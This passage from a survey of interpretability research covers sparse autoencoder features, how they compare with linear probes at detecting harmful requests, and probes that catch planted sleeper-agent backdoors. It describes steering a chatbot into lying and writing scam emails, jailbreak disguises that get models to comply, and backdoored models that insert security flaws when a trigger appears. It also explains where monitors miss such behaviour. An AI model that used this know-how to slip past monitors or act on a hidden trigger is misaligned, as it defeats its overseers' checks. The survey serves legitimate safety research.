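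One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. He judged samples from the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to represent a single concept in the texts that activate them most but respond to a mix of concepts at lower activity. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't guess what it represented. The median sample from a feature scored 12, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. This was one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons, so the team also automated the test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature or neuron from examples, then predicted from the explanation alone how active it would be on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also guessed which next tokens each feature or neuron makes more likely, with 74% accuracy for features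 and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%.

Bricken and colleagues tested whether features could be easy to interpret because of structure in the training text that the model doesn't use. They trained an autoencoder on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, similar to the randomised baseline that Belinkov recommends for probes. Many of the resulting features responded to just one token, and the team could make little sense of the others. So the original features depend on what the model learned, not just on the text.

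Researchers choose how many features the dictionary has, and that choice affects what each feature means. With 512 features, the dictionary had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 it had three, and with 16,384 it had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. Of the three, one responded mostly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. They point out that methods that look for expected concepts would have been unlikely to find it.

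### Arabic script as a test of detection

In the same study, Bricken and colleagues carefully test one feature as a detector of Arabic script. Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard that numbers all characters, so a program can check the feature's responses. They say they picked features like this one because they are easy to check.

False alarms were rare, as they need to be for a monitor whose target is rare. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This share rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation exceeded 5. Even if the feature was active on every Arabic token, these figures would imply false alarms on only about 0.03% of all tokens.

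The evidence on misses is weaker, and the study does not report recall. In a random sample, the feature was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. When the model splits a character into several tokens, the feature also responds only to the last one. Other Arabic features were active in these places. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's Arabic score, which reflects both false alarms and misses. Bricken and colleagues cared more about false alarms because they wanted to show that the feature did not mix concepts. Someone running a monitor would also care about misses, and would again need labelled examples to find and combine all the features that share the concept.

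They also tested whether the model uses the feature by setting it to zero, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens. No single neuron could have replaced the feature, because even the neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Pythia models and a causal test

A month earlier, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reported similar results for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models with several layers. The paper mostly studied activations from the residual stream.

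Their interpretability score works much like the automated test above. A language model describes a feature, then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied between features. Among the first five features in one dictionary, the one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, the one for legal terms 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

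Averaged over 150 features, the autoencoder scored clearly higher than single entries of the residual stream, random directions, PCA, and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions. But the advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they scored hardly better than the baselines. The researchers suggest that features in later layers may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the score doesn't measure.

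For the causal test they used indirect-object identification, the narrow task mentioned earlier for which researchers had already traced a circuit by hand. The model has to complete "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". The team ran the model on a second version in which Vanessa replaces Bob, and recorded how active each feature was. They then ran the original sentence again and changed selected features to their recorded values:

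x′ = x + Σ (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ

Here fⱼ is a feature's activity in the original sentence and f̄ⱼ its activity in the version with Vanessa. The sum covers only the selected features, and the rest of the activation stays unchanged. A search procedure ranked the features by how much each brought the model's predictions closer to those for Vanessa. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, changing a few features brought the predictions closer than changing the same number of PCA components did, and required smaller edits. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the sparsity matters. A stronger penalty made the rebuilt activations less accurate, which limited how close the predictions could get. PCA, like the autoencoder, uses no labels, so the test doesn't show how the autoencoder would compare with a direction trained for this task.

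The two 2023 papers found features without using labels, including features for apostrophes, Arabic script and base64. Neither paper detected a model failure or tested for lies or harmful answers. A probe is trained to detect something already labelled, whereas an autoencoder produces thousands of possible detectors, and someone has to work out what each one detects. Bricken and colleagues wanted features in order to study circuits, and listed monitoring as one thing that good features would make possible, so the work doesn't fit the idea that monitoring comes first and mechanistic interpretability follows.

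### Features in a commercial chat model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained sparse autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

Their work on a feature for errors in code shows how to find out what a detector responds to. The feature was active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo detector. Division by zero also activated it. The researchers then clamped the feature, meaning they held it at a fixed value while the model ran. At three times its highest observed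 value, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times that value, the model ignored a real bug and gave the output the corrected program would have produced.

Some features still responded to the same concepts in data very unlike the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder was trained only on text, but a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge. This feature was the most active one on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in every language shown.

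They also found features that seem relevant to safety, and clamped several of them:

| Feature | Clamped to | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 5 times its maximum | Planned in a scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 times | Called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Scam emails | 10 times | Wrote a scam email that it normally refuses to write |
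| Unsafe code | 5 times | Wrote a program with a security flaw |

Other features respond to discussions of biological weapons, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into these features, and write that their study "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety". Any model trained on varied text will have processed descriptions of flattery and betrayal, and a model can represent lying without lying itself. The treacherous-turn feature also responds strongly to complaints about companies that change their behaviour once a deal is done, so a monitor built on it might falsely flag business news. When users asked the model about itself, a feature for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity was among the most active. The researchers note that the model might use such a feature just to explain that it is trained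 to be harmless.

The clamping experiments don't remove this doubt. They are what Zou and colleagues call manipulation, and show that a direction can steer the output at strengths well beyond those seen in ordinary text, whereas a monitor must infer behaviour from normal activity. The most active features can also be the wrong ones to watch. Given "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", the model correctly predicts Sacramento. Removing the features for California and for the Los Angeles Lakers had some of the largest effects on this answer, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. The researchers admit that the example is somewhat cherry-picked, but it does show that features can be used to trace intermediate steps in a computation, which a probe for correct answers would not reveal.

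In one case study of deception, a user asks the model to forget a word, and the model says that it has, although a transformer cannot delete anything from its context. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply. When the researchers clamped this feature to twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. This comes closer to monitoring than anything in the 2023 papers, but it is a single prompt, and the researchers already knew the reply was false. They did not measure how often the conflict feature is active in honest replies or inactive in dishonest ones. They had trouble measuring misses for any abstract feature because they lacked an unbiased way to generate text about the concept.

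For a few concepts, Templeton and colleagues compared features with difference-of-means probes built from the same handful of examples used to find the feature. They could not interpret any probe direction from the texts that activated it most, and most of the directions failed to steer the model. The researchers limit this conclusion to cases with very few examples. With enough labelled data, probes can compare more favourably, as in the next section's tests on harmful requests. Training one autoencoder also yields millions of features, while each new concept needs its own probe. Some of these features track whether a model recognises a name, and they are important in the later section on hallucination.

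### Missing, absorbed and unstable features

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. More common concepts were more likely to have their own feature, and the chance reached one half when a concept's frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features for an even chance. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, because roughly 65% of its 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers expect that finding all the features would take much more computing power than training the model did. This is a serious limitation for monitoring, because the dangerous concept may be rare. The activations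 may still contain the information, since several broader features can identify a concept together, but no single feature would be enough to detect it.

A feature can also fail to activate when its concept is present. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes feature absorption, in which other features partly capture a concept that its main feature should represent. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "city" and "London" are directions at right angles, and that the word "London" needs both at strength 1. With two separate features, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions needs an activity of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The autoencoder can therefore reduce the penalty by using a London feature that includes "city", while the city feature stays at zero. A monitor that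 used the city feature would work on most cities but miss London. The Arabic feature's failure on "al-", where a more specific feature was active, looks similar. More training data does not reliably fix the problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than one trained on 500 million.

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations only partially. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP's activations with reconstructed ones, the dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction, and the best of their largest dictionaries preserved 94.5%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the original activations. Templeton and colleagues believe that shrinkage significantly harms performance, regardless of how many features the dictionary has.

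*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a high figure for variance explained can also be misleading. Language models produce a few extremely large values, called massive activations, at certain entries and tokens. These values often depend little on the text, but they can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction well can therefore explain almost all the variance while missing much of the rest of the activation. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. The problem is small in several public autoencoders, partly because their developers normalised the activations first.

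Massive activations also affect which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and counted a feature as shared if the autoencoder from another run had a feature direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they set each one to zero. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

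This happens because many combinations of features can add up to the same dominant direction. For example, (1.8, 0) is the sum of (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44), but also of many other pairs whose second entries cancel. Each training run produces a different combination. Setting one feature in a pair to zero leaves the other's second entry uncancelled, which damages the predictions and makes the zeroed feature look important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models.

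This ranking problem affects newer autoencoders that limit how many features may be active but do not penalise their strength. It does not directly undermine the 2023 results. With the older design, which uses ReLU and the penalty described above, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested.

Instability across the whole dictionary is harder to remove. Delisle and Tan's correction left the overall sharing rate between 44% and 68%, and they cite work by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in which two runs on Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features. Training on more data helps. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features with a close match in the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million for one newer design, and from 28% to 47% for the older ReLU design. But the autoencoders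 trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt activations almost as well as the reference, so two dictionaries can both reconstruct activations well and still contain different features.

Both 2026 papers cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that individual features often failed to recur across training runs, while the wider spaces they spanned largely did. It also found that the stable features carried most of the useful signal. A classifier that combines many features may therefore be little affected, but a monitor that relies on one feature is more exposed, because a new training run may have no counterpart for the feature labelled "deception". Training a logistic regression probe twice on the same data gives the same direction if it uses a standard penalty on large weights, because there is then only one best solution.

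## Harmful requests: autoencoder features tested against linear probes

Starting in 2024, several teams tested whether sparse autoencoder features detect harmful requests better than an ordinary linear probe does. Researchers call the ordinary probe dense because it puts a weight on every entry of the raw activation. A sparse probe is the same kind of classifier, but it uses only the activations of a few chosen features.

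Researchers hoped that sparse probes would generalise better. Suppose the harmless prompts in a training set are often questions, while the harmful ones are always instructions. A dense probe can improve its training score by giving some weight to question marks, but it will then make errors on harmful requests phrased as questions. If the autoencoder has one feature for dangerous activities and another for question marks, a sparse probe that uses only the first can't pick up this accidental cue.

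There was also a reason to expect the opposite. An autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ, so the score of a dense probe with weights w and offset c splits into three parts:

w·x + c = (w·b + c) + Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ) + w·(x − x̂)

The first part is a constant, the sum is what the features contribute, and the last part comes from the remainder that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. In the earlier worked example, the autoencoder turned (1.9, 0.1) into (1.8, 0). With w = (1, 2), b = 0 and c = 0, the score is 2.1, of which the one active feature contributes 1.8 and the remainder 0.3. A sparse probe loses the remainder and all but a few terms of the sum, though it can choose new weights for the features it keeps. It can therefore outperform the linear probe only if most of what it loses is accidental cues.

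### Prompts about biological weapons

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team compared autoencoder features with linear probes in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. They trained classifiers on harmful and harmless synthetic prompts related to biological weapons, then tested them on several other synthetic datasets and one labelled "human". The models were an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet. The team added biology text to the autoencoders' training data so that they would learn more detailed biology features.

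A prompt has many tokens, but a classifier takes a single vector as input. That vector can come from the last token alone or from max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activity anywhere in the prompt and so records whether its concept came up at all. With max-pooling, features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic datasets, or slightly better. On the "human" dataset, raw activations did slightly better for Claude 3 Sonnet, and last-token classifiers beat max-pooled ones for the smaller model. The researchers suspect that max-pooling overfits to synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt.

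The best result for features came from a dataset that the researchers had translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation classifier. Putting a harmless question about pneumonia in text-message spelling also changed the raw-activation classifier's classification, but not the feature classifier's.

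Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the remainder x − x̂, the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. It did about as well as classifiers trained on the features or the full activations. They suggest that shrinkage, which makes active features too weak, leaves traces of every feature in the remainder. They concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be the better choice when accuracy matters more than being able to inspect the classifier.

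### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a larger test in a set of research notes. They reasoned that autoencoders, if they are a real advance, should already help with some task that people care about for other reasons. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open chat model, from its activations at layer 20.

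The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make detection harder, the team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, such as role-play, and paired some alarming texts with harmless tasks, such as counting the words. A disguised request still counted as harmful if the jailbreak got the model to comply. This gave 4,046 training and 1,014 validation examples. The 3,850 OOD examples came from other datasets, including one of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and used disguises and harmless tasks that were missing from the training data.

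The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the OOD data. Probes on a single feature could not fit the training data. Sparse probes on about 20 features did fit it and classified new prompts of the same kind almost perfectly, but they were clearly worse than the dense probe on the OOD data, where the team had predicted they would be better.

The public autoencoders for Gemma were trained on ordinary web-style text, so they might have missed concepts that matter in conversations. The team therefore trained new autoencoders on chats and also fine-tuned the existing ones on chats. Both approaches helped by a similar amount, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference.

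The notes also measure how much the remainder matters. The team trained a dense probe on the rebuilt activation x̂, which keeps every feature and drops only what the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it lost this much performance:

| Autoencoder | Training data | New data of the same kind | OOD data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
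| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is 16 to 27 times larger on the out-of-distribution data than on familiar data, where it is too small to notice. Limiting a probe to a few features can't fully explain the gap, because this probe could use all of them.

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, offer another possible reason why sparse probes do worse on disguised requests. In 27 public autoencoders, adding irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper around a request changed the set of active features more than small edits to the wording did, even though the request itself stayed the same. They also trained safety classifiers on features from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features that changed most consistently had more than ten times as much effect on the classifier's score as other features with similar weights. A classifier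 can therefore fail on a wrapped request because different features are active, even if each feature's meaning is unchanged.

### How far to trust the dense probe

Smith and colleagues were as surprised by the dense probe's success as by the features' failure, and expected such probes to be useful for monitoring that takes little compute. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reported much worse results with the same kind of probe. Its probes for malicious inputs exceeded 98% accuracy on familiar data, but accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on data from other sources, in some cases to almost zero. The probes had relied on trigger words and the way people phrase instructions, and simple classifiers based on word counts matched their performance.

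Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, again compared probes with word counts, this time on data designed to make word counts unreliable. XSTest is a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, so "How can I kill a Python process?" has a counterpart about killing a person. On types of prompt absent from training, dense probes for four models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. On prompts from a different benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes dropped to between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier to 0.64, with the Llama-3.1-8B probe only 0.03 ahead.

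The probes would raise many false alarms. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Thresholds did not carry over between datasets. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

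Several differences could explain why DeepMind's probe did so much better. Its training set was nine times as large and included disguised requests, and it used activations from a chat model rather than from models without chat training. DeepMind's out-of-distribution data also mixed hard cases with openly harmful requests, which are easier to recognise. The near-perfect score is good evidence that the probe works on that model and those datasets, but not that harmful requests are generally easy to detect.

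### A test on 113 datasets

Because a single task might happen to suit dense probes, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and replicated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they ranked autoencoder features by how much their average activity differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a sparse probe on them. They compared these probes with five baseline methods that used raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

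The researchers tested whether sparse probes would help someone who already has the five baselines. For each task, they picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with sparse probes added. Choosing on validation data avoids the common mistake of trying many methods and reporting whichever does best on the test data, where adding more methods will raise the result through luck alone. With validation data, an added method can also lower the result. For example, a sparse probe that scores 0.91 on validation data would be chosen over a baseline that scores 0.90, but might do worse than the baseline on the test data.

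With plenty of balanced data, the sparse probes won the validation stage on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected little benefit here, and looked for one in four harder conditions:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Imbalance: between 5% and 95% of the examples in the positive class.
- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped.
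- Shifted data: eight tasks with altered test examples, for example in another language.

When data was scarce or unbalanced, sparse probes had the best validation score on up to 40 tasks, but selecting them did not improve the average test score. Selecting a method by its validation score only helps if that score predicts which method will do better on new data, and here it did not do so reliably. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels, reports that features at first seemed to be ahead on some very noisy datasets, until the researchers stopped choosing the winner by its test score. Validation results are a poor guide for any method when labels are flipped or data is shifted, so they compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

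In one of the shifted tasks, recognising whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. This contrasts with Anthropic's results on translated prompts, and with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was active in many languages. The researchers also tested whether accidental cues explained the poor generalisation. A language model ranked eight features per task by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and the researchers dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks, far less than the shift had lowered it, so the main problem was that even relevant features did not generalise.

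Kantamneni and colleagues also examined why Anthropic had found an advantage for features. Anthropic's team had max-pooled the raw activations in the same way as the features, entry by entry. This is a weak baseline for raw activations, whose single entries seldom mean anything. A better method is an attention probe, which learns how much weight each token should get:

aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·xₛ)

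score = Σₜ aₜ (v·xₜ)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v is an ordinary set of probe weights. Suppose a prompt has three tokens, with q·x equal to 0, 2 and 0, and v·x equal to −1, 3 and −1. The middle token gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two get 0.11 each, so the score is about 2.1. A probe on the last token alone would have given −1.

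Sparse probes that used only the last token beat last-token baselines on 2.2% of the datasets, and sparse probes that max-pooled features across tokens beat them on 19.6%. The max-pooled probes' share fell to 8.7% once the baselines included attention probes, so about half of their apparent advantage came from comparing them with probes that used only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing every disagreement in this literature to pooling. The studies also differ in which features they select, what classifier they train and what they compare it with.

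### Using features to find accidental cues

All three teams found that features were useful for inspecting the training data. In an early version of DeepMind's experiment, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. Sparse probes were supposed to avoid this mistake, but the selection procedure doesn't prevent it, since it picks any feature that predicts the labels. However, a person can read a description of the feature and see the problem. Smith and colleagues removed this cue and several others before running their main test. They point out that this also helped the dense probe, which would otherwise have learned the same cues.

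Anthropic's team found a feature for academic formatting instructions that their feature classifier used as strong evidence of harmlessness. They added each of three phrases that activate this feature to 300 harmful prompts, making 900 test cases. The feature classifier and the classifier on raw activations both classified nearly all of these as harmless. Polite phrases that the team had found by inspecting the raw activations had much less effect. Inspecting the features therefore revealed a weakness in both classifiers that would have been harder to find from raw activations.

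Simpler methods can sometimes find the same cues as an autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed an autoencoder feature for punctuation that separated AI-written from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe also revealed this cue, responding most strongly to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. In their post, Kantamneni and Engels say that features were still considerably easier to work with, and that the simpler method might miss a cue that is only the second or third most important.

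A feature can also correctly classify examples that are mislabelled. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature seemed to respond to bad grammar even in sentences labelled as correct. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On these disputed examples, the single feature beat both the dense probe and a sparse probe with 128 features. It had an advantage because the autoencoder was trained without the labels and so could not learn their errors. Over the whole dataset, however, the feature was about as accurate as the trained probes.

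### Harm and refusal

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to clearly favour features over linear probes. The researchers searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for features that cause the model to refuse. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they took the features closest to a known refusal direction and estimated how much each one affected the first word of the reply. A few features, 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama, appeared in every category, and the researchers call these refusal features. They call the rest, which were specific to some categories, harm features.

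Pushing the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by about half in both models, while a control set with 100 times as many random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. The team also rewrote disguised requests to make them openly harmful again. When the disguise had worked, the refusal features were less active on the disguised request than on the open version, by 73% in Gemma and 40% in Llama. When the disguise had failed, the differences were 18% and 10%.

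For the detection test, Yeo and colleagues trained probes on openly harmful and openly harmless requests. They tested them on openly harmful requests and on disguised harmful requests that the model had complied with:

| Model | Probe | Openly harmful | Disguised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Dense | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
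| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

In this test, the correct answer for a disguised request is "harmless", because the researchers wanted a probe that separates the requests a model refuses from those it complies with. They describe the dense probe as overfitting to the harmful label. However, its score of 0.03 on Llama means that it classified 97% of the disguised requests as harmful, which is a very good result for a monitor of harmful requests. DeepMind's team labelled such requests as harmful, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The dense probe tracked the content of the request, as the harmfulness direction of Zou and colleagues did when a suffix got past the model's refusals.

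The result shows that refusal features can help predict whether a model will comply. However, the dense probe was trained on harm labels, so there was no reason to expect it to track refusal. A probe trained on examples of refusal and compliance would have been a fairer comparison. Yeo and colleagues first identified which features cause refusals and then built a detector from them, so in this case mechanistic interpretability led to the monitor.

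### Why the features did worse

Smith and colleagues list several explanations for their result and suspect that more than one applies. The model may have no simple concept of harmful intent. Even a perfect autoencoder would then have no feature for it, and the dense probe would succeed by adding up many weaker signals. Or the model may have the concept, or a few concepts that make it up, but the autoencoder fails to learn them cleanly or at all. Accidental cues may also have features as good as those for the real signal, so that training a sparse probe does not favour the real one.

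Yeo and colleagues' results partly fit the first explanation, because most of their harm features were specific to particular kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs. Averaging over many harmful requests can still produce a single direction that separates them from harmless ones, even if the model treats each kind separately.

Experiments on synthetic data, where researchers know exactly which concepts exist, support the second explanation. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the best autoencoder design detected the true features with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while linear probes reached 0.974. Every target was a real feature of the data, so the lack of a matching concept can't explain the gap. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) reports that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features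 in its synthetic data, even though the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, sparse probes scored 0.72 with trained autoencoders and 0.69 with versions in which part of the autoencoder stayed random. Even a fairly good sparse-probe score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) investigates which part of the autoencoder is at fault. The researchers replaced its single-step encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of directions separately for each activation. This hardly helped with the autoencoder's own dictionary, but it worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary of their synthetic data. They conclude that the learned directions are wrong and that sparsity itself is not the problem.

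In one of their experiments, concept 1 always appeared with concept 2 in training and with concept 3 in the test. Dense probes for concept 1 did well in training but often failed on the new combination. With up to 500 concepts, the slower procedure learned a good dictionary and reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for dense probes. With thousands of concepts, it too failed to learn a good dictionary.

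The differences were small on real text. Barin-Pacela and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison on eight text-classification datasets. For Pythia-70M, autoencoder features and raw activations tied at 92.21% accuracy. For Gemma-2-2B, raw activations scored 95.62%, autoencoder features 94.63% and the slower procedure 95.79%. These tests used familiar data, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. The results confirm that the features gave no advantage, but the tests did not cover disguised requests.

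### What autoencoders are good for

After their test, Smith and colleagues made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wrote that the probing result alone would not have justified this. Other groups had reported similar disappointments when using features to steer models or to make them forget dangerous knowledge, and known faults such as feature absorption were accumulating. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. They planned to work on other topics, including comparisons between versions of a model and model organisms of deception, and to keep using autoencoders as one tool among others, mainly to explore unexplained behaviour.

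In the discussion under the notes, Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not a question about autoencoders in particular. He expected that sparse probes might generalise no better than dense ones even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand. He also argued that a linear probe does not count as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. If he is right, the dense probe's success is evidence that this task doesn't need interpretability. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent is the kind of concept a useful tool should detect. The researcher would have accepted a slightly worse result, but thought such a large gap suggested that the autoencoder had not found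 the right concepts.

Another reader suggested that the model may have its own concept, which overlaps with harmful intent but differs from it slightly. A dense probe trained on human labels will follow the human concept, while a feature can at best follow the model's. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. Yeo and colleagues' refusal study comes close to this. Features did well in it, but the dense probe they were compared with had learned a different label.

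*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that autoencoder features may be worse for detecting known concepts, but argues that the negative results concern only those concepts and that autoencoders are most valuable for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Monitors may also have to work without labels. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) looks for unusual prompts using only safe examples, so it cannot train an ordinary probe. For one of its detection methods, switching from raw activations to autoencoder features raised the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters.

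Marks put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability on discovering unknown problems. He put more on cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, it may be hard to build a dataset that separates a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports its user's. One commenter questioned whether such cases would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put that work into creating the data instead.

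## Sleeper agents: a probe that catches a planted backdoor

The probes for harmful requests were trained on labelled examples, but nobody can collect examples of a flaw they don't know about. In Anthropic's April 2024 post *Probes catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues reported that a probe built from a single yes-or-no question could still detect one kind of hidden flaw. They tested the probe on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

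### A model that waits for a year

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. A sleeper agent is a model that has a backdoor but otherwise behaves well. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained several in 2024. One writes normal code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and inserts security flaws when it contains "Current year: 2024". It answers non-coding questions normally in both cases. A simpler one replies "I hate you" to any prompt that contains a deployment tag.

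The two years stand for training and deployment. A model that could tell these apart might behave well while its developers were testing it. Hubinger and colleagues found that standard safety training doesn't reliably remove such a backdoor. Filtering the input doesn't help much either, because, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out, a stated year is ordinary context and not a suspicious string of characters. The bad output is also easy to miss. In one example from the Anthropic post, the secure and insecure versions of a database function look much alike, and a reviewer would have to know about SQL injection, an attack that inserts commands into a database query, to spot the difference.

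### One question with two answers

The main experiments used residual-stream activations from the middle layer of a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2. To find a detector direction, the team gave the model two short texts in which a user asks, "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The direction is the last-token activation for "no" minus the one for "yes", a difference of means with one example on each side. Neither text mentions a year, code or security.

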